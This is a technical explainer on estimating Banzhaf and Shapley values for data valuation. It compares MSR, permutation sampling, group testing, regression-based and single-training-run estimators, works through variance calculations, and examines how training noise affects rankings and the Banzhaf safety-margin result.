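### Does only the Banzhaf value allow this?

Wang and Jia claim that an efficient estimator of this kind exists only for the Banzhaf value. If true, this would be a strong practical reason to prefer it to the Shapley value.

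Extending MSR to the Shapley value by keeping the coin tosses and multiplying each score by a correction factor would give an unstable estimate, because the factors can be enormous. With 24 examples, the score of the coalition that contains only example i needs a factor of 2^23/24, or about 350,000, and that coalition comes up once in 17 million draws on average. The estimate would usually miss it and jump when it appeared.

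Wang and Jia prove that no way of drawing coalitions removes the need for this correction when estimating the Shapley value. Three players are enough to show why. Suppose some distribution over coalitions makes every player's Shapley value a difference of two plain means, one over the coalitions that contain the player and one over those that don't. Given that the coalition contains player i, the probability of drawing each coalition must then equal the Shapley weight of i's marginal contribution to the rest of it. Given that it doesn't contain i, the probability must equal the weight of i's contribution to that coalition. With three players, these weights are 1/3 for a contribution to the empty coalition, 1/6 for a contribution to each one-player coalition, and 1/3 for a contribution to the two-player coalition.

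Now compute the probability of drawing the coalition {a} in two ways:

- Through a, which is in it: P(a in) · 1/3.
- Through b, which is not: P(b out) · 1/6.

These must be equal, so P(a in) is half of P(b out). Doing the same for the coalition {a, c} gives P(a in) · 1/6 = P(b out) · 1/3, so P(a in) is twice P(b out). Both equations can hold only if the two probabilities are zero, and then the means are undefined.

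In general, the argument requires the ratio between the weights for consecutive coalition sizes to be constant. Banzhaf weights meet this condition because they are all equal, but Shapley weights don't, because they fall towards the middle sizes and then rise again.

But every geometric sequence of weights passes too. Wang and Jia note this exception in their proof but set it aside because the Banzhaf value was the only data valuation method they knew of with such weights. Li and Yu (2023) study the whole family, called weighted Banzhaf values, in which each other player joins a coalition with probability w instead of one half. The MSR estimator draws coalitions with the same probability w, then subtracts the plain mean utility of coalitions without the player from that of coalitions with the player. It is unbiased whenever w lies strictly between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 guarantee takes on the order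 of (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) utility evaluations, as it does for the ordinary Banzhaf value.

The theorem is also narrower than the claim, since it covers only estimators that draw all coalitions from one distribution, classify them only by whether they contain player i, and subtract one plain mean from another. Each of the Shapley estimators below fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Reusing coalitions for the Shapley value

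Jia and colleagues use group testing to estimate the difference between two players' Shapley values from coalitions that contain exactly one of them. They draw all coalitions from a single distribution that favours very small and very large ones, but how they use a coalition's score depends on which of the two players it contains. The original method then searches for values that fit all the estimated differences and sum to U(N).

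*A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) simplifies this by adding an artificial player that never changes the utility. The artificial player's Shapley value is zero, so the difference in Shapley value between player i and the artificial player is the value of i. This removes the search and halves the number of samples the guarantee requires.

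Wang and Jia also point out that group testing reuses far fewer of its sampled coalitions than it seems to. A coalition that contains both i and the artificial player, or neither, adds nothing to the estimate for i. The useful share is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about 13% for 1,000 players. Group testing has a far better guarantee than permutation sampling, but Wang and Jia list four studies in which it did not perform noticeably better. They explain that permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, which keeps the variance low when n is small.

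Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, keep the two plain means but draw the coalitions for each from a different distribution. The first favours small coalitions, and each draw updates the "with" means of the players it contains. The second favours large coalitions, and each draw updates the "without" means of the players it leaves out. The paper proves that this pair is the only one that works.

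With 1,000 players, a draw again updates only about 13% of them, or 134 on average. The variance of an estimate from T evaluations is at most of order log n/(T − n), while the corresponding bound for permutation sampling is of order n/T. Kolpaczki and colleagues also give a stratified version, which keeps separate means for each coalition size and uses every coalition to update every player.

The Shapley formula gives the same weight to a coalition of s other players as to one of n−1−s. We can therefore replace the coalition without player i by the complement of the coalition with i, meaning everyone left out of it. J. Zhang, Sun and colleagues built an estimator on this in 2023. As *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes it, each draw picks a random coalition size, picks a coalition of that size, and trains one model on the coalition and another on its complement. Every member of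 the coalition gets the coalition's score minus the complement's, and everyone else gets the negative of that difference. The estimator averages each player's results separately for each size, then takes the mean of these averages.

In the three-example game, drawing {a} means comparing U(a) = 0.70 with U(bc) = 0.62. The difference, 0.08, goes into a's average for size 1, and −0.08 goes into the averages of b and c for size 2. Two evaluations therefore update all three players. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) gives this as the method's advantage over marginal contributions, each of which updates only one player. The difference between the utilities of a coalition and its complement is twice the odd part of the utility, so the even part does not affect the estimate.

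### One sample fits all

In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu make the simplest form of reuse, in which each trained model updates every player's estimate, work for any semivalue. For each coalition size s, they take the mean utility of the size-s coalitions that contain player i and subtract the mean utility of the size-(s−1) coalitions that don't. The difference is i's average marginal contribution at that size, and a semivalue is a weighted average of these differences.

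In the three-example game, the differences for example a are 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, 0.71 − 0.65 = 0.06 and 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. Weighting them equally gives the Shapley value, and weighting them by ¼, ½ and ¼ gives the Banzhaf value, so the same trained models can be used for both.

The algorithm for n players is:

1. Evaluate the empty coalition, the full set, every single player, and every coalition that leaves out one player. This takes 2n + 2 evaluations and makes the means for the extreme sizes exact.
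2. Draw a size s between 2 and n−2, with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)).
3. Draw a coalition of that size at random and compute its utility.
4. For each player in the coalition, update the "with" mean for size s. For each player outside it, update the "without" mean for size s.
5. After the last draw, combine each player's means with the weights of the semivalue one wants.

Step 2 draws very small and very large coalitions more often than medium-sized ones. With 1,000 players, size 2 comes up about eleven times as often as size 500. This compensates for a coalition of two players updating only two of the "with" means, and a coalition of 998 updating only two of the "without" means.

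Li and Yu designed their method so that the formula never multiplies a score by a large factor and every sampled coalition updates every player. The first property holds because the weights in step 5 never exceed one, and the second because each coalition counts for a player whether or not the player is in it. The method also avoids Wang and Jia's impossibility result. Within one coalition size the Shapley weights are all equal, so a plain mean is correct there, and the method combines the sizes only at the end.

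It has been proven that estimating the Shapley value with an ℓ2 guarantee takes on the order of n log n evaluations, the same order as estimating the Banzhaf value with MSR. The previous best for the Shapley value was group testing, at n(log n)².

To see what this amounts to for real numbers, one can put n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 into the formulas from the proofs:

| Estimator | Value | Growth with n | Evaluations for the ℓ2 guarantee |
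|---|---|---|---|
| Paired sampling | Banzhaf | n² log n | 4.2 billion |
| MSR | Banzhaf | n log n | 37 million |
| Permutation sampling | Shapley | n² log n | 2.1 billion |
| Group testing | Shapley | n (log n)² | 59 million |
| One sample fits all | Shapley | n log n | 67 million |

The last two rows are in the reverse of the expected order because the proof for group testing uses a sharper inequality. Differences of a factor of two mean little here, since tighter proofs could change them. The figures also don't predict performance in practice. Group testing has a guarantee 35 times better than that of permutation sampling but does not beat it in experiments.

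### The test with 24 examples

Li and Yu checked the two properties on 24 images of clothing. The utility was the loss of LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on each subset with a fixed random seed. Computing exact values takes 2^24 evaluations, about 17 million, which is feasible for a network this small.

The first experiment compared ten estimators that work for any semivalue, averaging over 30 random seeds. For the Banzhaf value, MSR both reuses coalitions and avoids large factors, and it did clearly better than a method that only avoids large factors and one that only reuses coalitions. Some methods with very large factors showed sudden jumps in error, as expected when they sample a rare coalition with a huge factor.

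A larger comparison covered twelve estimators on three datasets of 24 examples and three synthetic games with 64, 128 and 256 players. It measured average relative error at budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations per player for the datasets and 2,000 for the games. For the Shapley value, the one-sample-fits-all estimator had the lowest error throughout. The best earlier method in the comparison was the complement estimator, which also has both properties but no proven rate.

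The result supports the idea that these two properties matter, but the tests used an unusually large number of evaluations. At 20,000 evaluations per example, 24 examples require training 480,000 models, and 1,000 examples would require 20 million. The dataset tests therefore don't show which method is best for someone who can train only a few models per example.

With 1,000 players, a given player appears in a sampled coalition of size 2 only about once in 67,000 draws, and until then the algorithm leaves the corresponding mean at zero. If the true mean accuracy is 0.5, each such gap shifts the Shapley estimate by 0.0005. That is more than the average value of an example in a dataset that raises accuracy by 0.40, which is 0.0004. Li and Yu's theorem assumes an error target small enough to rule this out. They note that fixing the number of draws for each mean in advance removes the assumption,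 but the method still needs that many draws. Filling each gap with the average score of all sampled coalitions of that size would probably avoid most of the error.

### What remains of Banzhaf's advantage

The advantage in the guaranteed number of evaluations no longer exists. *Adalina* (2026) further lowers the number for the Shapley value and other semivalues, to the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ), using memory proportional to n. The paper also shows that for the Shapley value, the size distribution in Li and Yu's method is the only one that minimises the number of evaluations. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) groups Li and Yu's estimator with MSR, separately from marginal-contribution methods and regression-based methods.

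The Banzhaf value's remaining advantage is mostly simplicity. MSR needs two running means per player, while Li and Yu's One Sample Fits All algorithm needs two per player for each coalition size, or about two million for 1,000 players. Each player is in about half of the sampled coalitions, so MSR updates both of that player's means often and needs no separate treatment of the smallest and largest coalitions. MSR can also estimate values for all players after training a handful of models, whereas Li and Yu's algorithm trains 2n + 2 models for n players before its first random draw.

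MSR is also better than a general-purpose sample for estimating only Banzhaf values. When Li and Yu use one fixed distribution of sizes for all semivalues, the number of models to train for the Banzhaf value grows like n^1.5 log n, because the fixed distribution rarely draws the middle sizes, where nearly all of the Banzhaf weight lies. With 1,000 players, sizes 450 to 550 get only about 7% of the draws. Adjusting the distribution to the Banzhaf value brings the growth back to n log n, and in the tests with 24 examples the adjusted version had a lower error than MSR. The fixed version is still useful for comparing several semivalues, since the same trained models can be used to estimate all of them.

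## Which estimate is more precise for the same number of trained models?

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values, while paired subset sampling and maximum sample reuse (MSR) estimate Banzhaf values. With T evaluations, the precision of each method depends on how many samples it gives each player and how much those samples vary.

- **Permutation sampling.** T evaluations pay for T/n passes, and each pass gives every player one marginal contribution. The variance of a player's estimate is n·Var(marginal)/T.
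- **Paired subset sampling.** A marginal contribution takes two evaluations and serves one player, so each player gets T/(2n) of them. The variance is 2n·Var(marginal)/T.
- **MSR.** About half of the T coalitions contain the player and half don't. The mean of T/2 scores has a variance of about 2·Var(U)/T, so the difference between two such means has a variance of about 4·Var(U)/T.

Var(marginal) is the variance of the player's marginal contribution over the coalitions the method draws, and Var(U) is the variance of the score over random coalitions. Both variances include training noise.

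MSR removes the factor n, but its variance depends on the spread of the scores themselves instead of the spread of their differences, because the coalitions it compares also differ in members other than the point being valued.

The formula for MSR holds only if the estimator divides by the actual group sizes. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* instead writes MSR with fixed weights, which makes the variance depend on the squares of the scores. With accuracies around 0.88 and T = 100,000, fixed weights give a standard error of about 0.006 even if all the scores are identical, whereas dividing by the actual group sizes would give zero.

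### When does reuse pay off?

Setting the formulas equal gives the number of players, n, at which two estimators are equally precise. MSR is more precise than paired sampling if n > 2·Var(U)/Var(marginal), and more precise than permutation sampling if n > 4·Var(U)/Var(marginal). The second comparison needs more care because MSR estimates Banzhaf values and permutation sampling estimates Shapley values.

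In the three-example game, Var(U) is 0.01 and Var(marginal) for c is 0.0057, so the break-even point against paired sampling is 3.5 players. The game has only three, so paired sampling is slightly more precise for c, with a variance of 0.034/T against 0.040/T.

Var(U) usually grows with n, because more players mean more sources of variation, so a large dataset does not guarantee that MSR is more precise, even though the formulas suggest it does. The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard bound on the variance of a function of independent inputs, implies that 4·Var(U) is at most the sum of all players' mean squared marginal contributions. If the players are alike and each has Banzhaf value β, that sum is n·(Var(marginal) + β²). The corresponding figure for paired sampling is 2n·Var(marginal).

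For any number of players, MSR is therefore at least as precise as paired sampling whenever the standard deviation of a marginal contribution is at least β. It can be less precise only if a player adds nearly the same amount to every coalition. That is rare for single training examples, which typically add far less to the score than the score varies between training runs.

### Two extreme cases

With n = 1,000 examples and T = 100,000 evaluations, permutation sampling completes 100 passes, paired sampling gets 50 marginal contributions per example, and MSR compares two groups of about 50,000 scores for each example.

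In the first case, every example adds exactly 0.0005 to the score of any coalition and training has no noise, so one pass or one pair per example gives the exact values. For MSR, the size of a random coalition has a standard deviation of 15.8, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.0079. The difference between two means of 50,000 such scores has a standard deviation of 0.00005, a tenth of the value being estimated.

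In the second case, no example has any effect, and the scores differ only through training noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.014, which falls to 0.0014 after averaging 100 differences and to 0.002 after averaging 50. The error of MSR is 0.00006.

| Standard error, n = 1,000, T = 100,000 | Additive utility, no noise | Noise only |
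|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (Shapley) | 0 | 0.0014 |
| Paired subset sampling (Banzhaf) | 0 | 0.002 |
| MSR (Banzhaf) | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |

If the additive utility has training noise, MSR becomes more precise than permutation sampling once the noise's standard deviation exceeds 0.00035, which is less than the value of a single example.

### Is the error small compared with the value?

MSR and permutation sampling estimate different quantities, so the table's figures under noise, which make MSR look more than 20 times as precise, are not directly comparable. The Banzhaf value of a training example is usually much smaller than its Shapley value, because most coalitions are middle-sized and one more example adds little to a coalition of that size.

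For an illustration, suppose the score depends only on the number of examples s, with

U(s) = 0.9 − 0.4/√(s+1),

plus training noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Accuracy rises from 0.50 with no data to 0.887 with 1,000 examples. The average Shapley value is 0.387/1,000, or about 0.00039. The Banzhaf value is the average gain at sizes around 500, which is about 0.000018, or 22 times smaller.

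To find the number of evaluations that brings the standard error down to the value itself:

- For permutation sampling, Var(marginal) is 0.00020 from noise plus 0.00002 from the steep start of the curve, or 0.00022 in total. Setting 1,000 · 0.00022/T equal to 0.00039² gives T ≈ 1.5 million.
- For MSR, Var(U) is almost exactly the noise variance of 0.0001. Setting 4 · 0.0001/T equal to 0.000018² gives T ≈ 1.25 million.
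- For paired sampling, the same calculation gives about 1.25 billion.

MSR has a smaller absolute error, but the value it estimates is smaller by almost the same factor, so the two methods have almost the same relative error. For both, the error would be as large as the value itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the value would take 100 times as many evaluations.

The near tie depends on the shape of the curve. If the square root in the formula is replaced by another power, the answer changes a lot:

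| Utility | Evaluations, permutation sampling | Evaluations, MSR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.4/(s+1)^¼ | 1.9 million | 0.23 million |
| 0.9 − 0.4/(s+1)^½ | 1.5 million | 1.25 million |
| 0.9 − 0.4/(s+1) | 1.5 million | 157 million |

If performance keeps improving slowly up to the full dataset, adding a point to a middle-sized coalition still improves the model, and MSR gives the more precise estimate. If the learning curve flattens early, the Banzhaf values are close to zero.

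These calculations treat all examples as interchangeable, but the reason for valuing data is to find differences between examples. Ranking two real examples reliably requires an error that is small compared with the gap between their values, which may be larger or smaller than the average value. For instance, the values of a mislabelled example and a clean one can differ by several times the average. The calculations also assume the same noise at every coalition size.

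### The comparison on MNIST

Wang and Jia compared MSR with Shapley estimators on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Because Banzhaf and Shapley values have different scales, they compared rankings. They added samples in batches and, after each batch, computed the rank correlation between the new estimates and the previous ones. They call this the Relative Spearman Index. The MSR ranking stabilized much faster than the rankings from permutation sampling and group testing.

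The index measures agreement between successive estimates, not error. Each estimate includes all the samples from the one before it, so the two agree even if both are wrong. Suppose every example has a value of zero and the estimates are pure noise. The correlation between the averages after k and k+1 equal batches is then √(k/(k+1)), which is 0.95 after ten batches and 0.99 after 50. The rankings would seem to have converged even though the true values are all equal.

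This effect should help every method about equally, so MSR's lead is probably still some evidence that its ranking contains less noise. It doesn't show that the ranking is close to the true Banzhaf ranking, which nobody can compute for a dataset of this size. A more informative check would be to split the samples into two halves, compute a ranking from each, and correlate the two rankings. If the rankings were pure noise, the correlation would be zero on average.

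### Using regression to reduce the variance

In the additive example, all of MSR's error comes from chance differences in the other members of the two groups. Regression can correct for these differences because it estimates all the players' effects at once.

*Kernel Banzhaf* does this for Banzhaf values. It codes each coalition as a row with +½ for each player in it and −½ for each player outside it, and regresses the utilities on these rows. The paper proves that the regression coefficients are exactly the raw Banzhaf values when all 2^n coalitions are used. In practice, the method evaluates a random sample of coalitions together with their complements and solves the smaller regression. For the additive utility with 1,000 players, it would give the exact values after 2,000 evaluations if the 1,000 pairs were linearly independent, while MSR still has an error of 10% after 100,000 evaluations.

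The paper tested this on eight datasets with T = 20n. The table shows the median relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared values, for five of them:

| Dataset (number of players) | Paired sampling | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8) | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Bank (16) | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| NHANES (79) | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | under 0.0001 |
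| Communities and Crime (101) | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD (241) | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

MSR did worse than paired sampling on all eight datasets, despite its better guarantee. The variance formulas explain why. For an additive utility without noise, the relative squared error of MSR is (n−1)/T, or about 0.05 when T = 20n, which matches the table almost exactly. The errors of paired sampling imply that the variance of a marginal contribution was only about 2% to 17% of its squared mean, so each player added much the same amount to every coalition, which is the only situation where MSR loses.

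The players in these tests were input features, not training examples. The utility was the prediction of an already trained model with some of its inputs hidden. Such utilities have no training noise and are often close to additive. Utilities for training data are usually noisy and far from additive, so the ranking of the methods probably doesn't carry over.

The benefit of regression may not carry over either, because regression can't remove training noise. When the scores are pure noise, the regression estimate has the same variance as MSR, or slightly higher because it has to fit n coefficients. In the learning-curve illustration, differences between coalitions account for less than 0.1% of Var(U), so regression can remove almost none of the variance. It should help more if training is deterministic, as with logistic regression, or if the players are large enough to have visible effects.

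### Regression for Shapley values

The Shapley values also solve a regression problem, in which the coefficients must sum to v(N). KernelSHAP solves it on a sample of coalitions and strongly favours very small and very large ones. With 1,000 players, 13% of its draws have either one member or 999. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) instead samples by leverage score, a standard measure of how much each row, here a coalition, can influence a regression. Musco and Witter prove in it that all coalitions of the same size have the same score, so sampling by leverage score only requires drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n−1 and then a random coalition of that size.

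Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n log n evaluations to come close to the best possible fit. On average it had about half the error of the optimised version of KernelSHAP in a widely used library. The improvement was largest when the budget was small compared with n and when the utilities were noisy. Both conditions are typical of training data, but these tests also used input features, not training data.

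*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* combines regression with MSR in a method called Regression MSR:

1. Evaluate a random sample of coalitions.
2. Fit a simple function f that predicts U(S) from the members of S.
3. Compute the values of f exactly, which is fast for linear functions and decision trees.
4. Apply MSR to the prediction errors U(S) − f(S), and add the result to the values of f.

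This works because semivalues are linear, so the value under the scores U is the value under the fitted function f plus the value under the prediction errors U − f. The variance then depends on the size of the errors instead of the whole scores. To keep the estimates unbiased, the method fits f on nine tenths of the sample, corrects it on the remaining tenth, and rotates through all ten parts.

With T = 40n, the average relative squared errors for Shapley values on eight datasets were:

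| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Regression MSR, linear function | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Regression MSR, decision trees | 0.00014 |

For Banzhaf values on the larger datasets, the tree version had an error of 0.00006, compared with 0.053 for Li and Yu's one-sample-fits-all estimator. Li and Yu's estimator also did worse at estimating Shapley values than a method that averages marginal contributions. But it was the most accurate in Li and Yu's own tests on 24 training images. Near-additive, noiseless utilities probably explain this reversal too.

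The tree results may be too optimistic. On datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so trees were well suited to imitating it. The tree version also did worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets, which are the relevant ones for data valuation because training 40,000 models to value 1,000 examples takes a lot of compute.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the approach to interactions, which measure how much a group of players achieves together beyond what its members achieve separately. They also fit trees and correct them with MSR. The correction reliably helped for single players, but for groups of k players its variance can grow like n^(k−1)/T, so they recommend it mainly with fewer than 30 players or with budgets much larger than n^(k−1).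 Otherwise, they recommend using the uncorrected trees despite their bias.

### Shapley values with reuse under noise

Regression MSR also changes the result of the learning-curve illustration. Let f(S) be the average score of coalitions of the same size as S. Since f depends only on size, its Shapley values are equal shares of the total. If the estimated curve is accurate, MSR only has to average out training noise.

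Suppose each draw picks a size s uniformly from 0 to n and then a random coalition of that size. A player's estimate weights the coalition's score by (n+1)/s if the player is in the coalition and by −(n+1)/(n−s) if not. Averaging the squares of these weights gives a variance of about 2(1 + ½ + … + 1/n)·τ²/T, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 1,000 players this is 15τ²/T, compared with 2,000τ²/T for permutation sampling. The error therefore falls to the size of the average Shapley value after about 10,000 evaluations rather than 1.5 million.

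In this illustration, the best choice is a Shapley estimator that reuses every coalition, which does better than both permutation sampling and MSR for Banzhaf values. Its noise is somewhat higher than that of MSR, but the Shapley value it estimates is 22 times larger than the Banzhaf value.

Real data would be less favourable. The score of a three-member coalition depends heavily on which members it has, so the prediction errors for small coalitions, which have the largest weights, would be much larger than the noise. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a lower limit for this method, and how far real datasets are from it would have to be measured.

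### What a trained model costs

Comparing the methods by number of evaluations assumes that all training runs take equally long. With retraining from scratch, permutation sampling and MSR take about the same time per run on average, because the average coalition has n/2 members in both. The methods differ in how easily they run in parallel and in how much work each run can reuse from the previous one.

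MSR and paired sampling can draw all their coalitions in advance, so with enough machines every model can train at the same time. Permutation sampling can do this too, as long as it retrains each model from scratch. If it stops passes early or keeps updating the same model throughout a pass, the steps within that pass must run in order, although different passes can still run in parallel.

With retraining, a full pass of permutation sampling over 1,000 examples processes about 500,000 examples, counting repeats. If one model can be updated an example at a time, the same pass processes only 1,000, about as many as two MSR evaluations. Permutation sampling could then make 500 times as many passes for the same number of processed examples. In the noise-only case, this would reduce its error from 0.0014 to 0.00006, the same as MSR's. The calculation ignores the computation needed to score the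 model after every step, and it doesn't apply to neural networks.

MSR has no comparable shortcut. Two random coalitions share only about half of their members, so adapting a model trained on one to the next would require unlearning 250 examples and training on 250 others.

For some models, there is another way to reduce the number of training runs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) covers alignment, the stage of training that adjusts a language model to human preferences. Its method reconstructs the utility of a coalition without a separate alignment run. The reconstruction works for any semivalue, so switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values requires no further alignment runs, and it can be combined with any of the sampling estimators.

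### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

The exact method of Zhang and colleagues finds the Banzhaf value of a training point i for one test point, with two classes and equal votes, roughly as follows:

1. Sort the training points by their distance from the test point.
2. Among the points closer than i, count the subsets with each combination of size and vote balance. Only sizes below k matter, because i has no vote if k members of the coalition are closer.
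3. Among the points farther away than i, count the ways to fill the remaining places. Record the label of the last neighbour as well, because i pushes that neighbour out of the vote.
4. Combine the two counts, add up the coalitions in which i changes the result, and divide by 2^(n−1).

If training point i has the right label, adding it can only turn a wrong prediction into a right one, so the method doesn't need to separately count coalitions where adding i makes a right prediction wrong. The method computes each point's counts from those of the next point, so the total time is almost proportional to n.

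On synthetic data with a single test point, this method handled a million training points within a ten-hour limit, and the version for weighted votes handled 10,000. Exact Shapley methods for the same right-or-wrong score did not finish with 10,000 points, and evaluating every coalition did not finish with 30.

Because the exact values are available, Zhang and colleagues could also test sampling on far more than 24 examples. Their coalition sampler draws one random coalition and computes every point's marginal contribution to it, which takes little computation because only the closest k+1 members matter. They compared it with sampling random permutations and reweighting the marginal contributions to give Banzhaf values. For the same number of samples, the permutation version was slower, less stable and further from the exact values.

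This is probably because a permutation visits all coalition sizes equally often. With 10,000 points, 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on 2% of the sizes, so most of the credits have almost no weight in the Banzhaf estimate. Coalition sampling was 25 times faster than the exact weighted method with a maximum error of about 2% of the highest value. It was no faster than the exact method for equal votes.

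These values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier can use features from a neural network, but it is uncertain how well the results transfer to the network itself. Even for the classifier, the results depend on the choice of score. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, they found more of the flipped labels with Shapley values based on the share of correct neighbours than with Banzhaf values based on right-or-wrong predictions. But correcting the points with the lowest Banzhaf values often improved accuracy more, because many mislabelled points had no effect on any prediction.

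### Values from a single training run

For large neural networks, even a few hundred training runs take too much compute. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by valuing data within one particular run. A neural network learns in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. At every step, the players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset is how much the validation loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the validation data, would fall if the step used only that subset. The value of an example is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

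A single step changes the model so little that a simple approximation is accurate. To first order, the value of example z at a step is

η · ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(z),

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. An example has a positive value if learning from it also lowers the validation loss. A second-order version adds the interaction with the rest of the batch, which reduces the value of examples that have close copies in it.

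The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same in both versions. In the first-order version, an example contributes the same amount to every subset of the batch, so all semivalues are equal. The only interactions in the second-order version are between pairs of examples, and both values split each interaction equally between the two examples.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would be slow. For a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients can instead be computed as the product of two much smaller dot products, one between the layer's inputs and one between the gradients at its outputs. Ordinary training already computes these inputs and output gradients if the validation example is in the batch. On the language model GPT-2 small, ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second, compared with 70.5 for training with first-order values and 34.4 with second-order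 values. Computing every gradient separately reduced the speed to 4.2 for first-order values and 1.8 for second-order values.

Wang and colleagues checked the approximation at one training step with a batch of 16. Compared with a reference estimate from 1,000 permutations, the first-order values had a root mean squared error of about 0.0003. They also valued part of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and found that about 16% of it had negative second-order values. After they removed that text and retrained, GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the values are useful for cleaning data, although it doesn't show that they match the values from retraining.

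They aren't meant to match. Each step starts from a model that has already learned from the whole dataset, so the method can't show how a model would have turned out if an example had been left out from the start. It also needs the validation data before training starts, and its fast version doesn't yet support Adam, a very common training algorithm. The values are useful for finding out which data shaped a particular model, but deciding whether to buy a dataset for future models requires an average over many training runs, which still means retraining.

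## What happens when the same training data gives a different score on each run?

A neural network starts training from random parameters and sees the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same coalition usually end with slightly different accuracies. U(S) is therefore random, and so is every value computed from it. Wang and Jia point out that most earlier work avoided the problem by using logistic regression trained without randomness.

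Training noise can change the order of two examples even if every run uses the same coalitions. Subtracting player j's semivalue from player i's gives

value(i) − value(j) = Σ a(S) · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j})],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither player, and a(S) = p(s) + p(s+1). The weights a(S) add up to one. The order of i and j therefore depends on a weighted average of comparisons, each between a model trained on S with i and a model trained on S with j. If the noise in this average exceeds the true gap, the two examples can swap places.

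In the three-example game, adding a to the empty coalition raises the score by 0.10 more than adding c does, and adding a to b raises it by 0.18 more. So a's value is 0.14 higher than c's under both Shapley and Banzhaf weights, and noise of 0.01 per score won't reverse their order. But a and b have equal values, so even slight noise will rank one above the other. Large datasets contain many examples with almost equal values, and noise can change their order too.

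One remedy is to define U(S) as the average score over all possible runs and estimate it by training several models on each coalition. Wang and Jia reject this because it takes too much compute. Repeated training is also inefficient, because training once on each of ten coalitions averages out the noise just as well as training ten times on one, and covers more coalitions.

### The safety margin

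Wang and Jia instead look for the semivalue whose ranking withstands the most noise. They define this as follows:

1. Treat the utility as a list of 2^n scores, one for each coalition. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these scores.
2. Consider only pairs of examples that the undisturbed scores clearly distinguish. For every coalition size from 0 to n−2, adding i must give a score at least t higher, on average, than adding j.
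3. The safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that can reverse the order of such a pair, for the least favourable utility.

They prove that the margins are

- t for leave-one-out,
- t(n−1)/√(Σ 1/C(n−2, k−1)) for the Shapley value, with k running from 1 to n−1,
- t·2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue.

| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
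| 10 | t | 5.8t | 16t |
| 20 | t | 13t | 512t |
| 1,000 | t | 706t | about 10^150 t |

An adversary who can change the scores only by a limited total amount would change those with the most weight. With leave-one-out, only two scores affect the order of examples i and j. With Shapley weights and 1,000 examples, four scores have a weight of 1/999 each: those of i alone, of j alone, of all examples except i, and of all examples except j. The weights of the middle-sized coalitions are below 10^−300. With Banzhaf weights, every coalition that contains exactly one of the two examples has the same weight, so the adversary has no reason to favor any of them and has to change half of all the scores.

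The proof uses the fact that weights with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Here, p(s) + p(s+1) must be equal for every s, so semivalues that alternate between two weights for odd and even coalition sizes have the same margin as the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia set these aside because there is no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently.

The published margins are all √2 times too large. Lowering one score by t/2 and raising the other by t/2 is enough to reverse a leave-one-out ranking, and the size of that disturbance is t/√2, not t. The proof includes only one of the two scores in each comparison. This error doesn't affect the ratios between the margins.

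### How much protection does the margin give?

The figure of 10^150 is much less impressive than it looks, because the disturbance is also spread over 2^n scores. Noise with standard deviation σ in each score gives a total disturbance of about σ·2^(n/2). Banzhaf's margin therefore guarantees the order only if σ is below about t/2, or 0.35t after the correction.

The value t is the smallest gap at any coalition size, usually found at the largest sizes, where one example hardly matters. On the learning curve from the previous section, 0.9 − 0.4/√(s+1), a typical example adds about 0.000006 to a coalition of 999. Training noise of 0.01 is more than a thousand times larger, so the guarantee doesn't cover a realistic case.

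Training noise is not adversarial, however, and most of it cancels if it is independent across runs. With 1,000 players and a model trained on each of the 2^1,000 coalitions, noise of 0.01 per score would shift the difference between two Shapley values by only about 0.00002, a twentieth of the average Shapley value in the illustration. The Shapley ranking would be fairly stable except for near ties. In practice, most of the instability arises because one can train on only a small number of coalitions, which the safety margin does not account for.

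The theorem is also limited by its premise that i beats j by at least t at every coalition size. Under that premise, every semivalue ranks i above j when there is no noise, so the margin compares the semivalues only on pairs where they agree. It does not cover examples that are very useful in small coalitions and redundant in large ones, and the choice of semivalue matters most for those examples.

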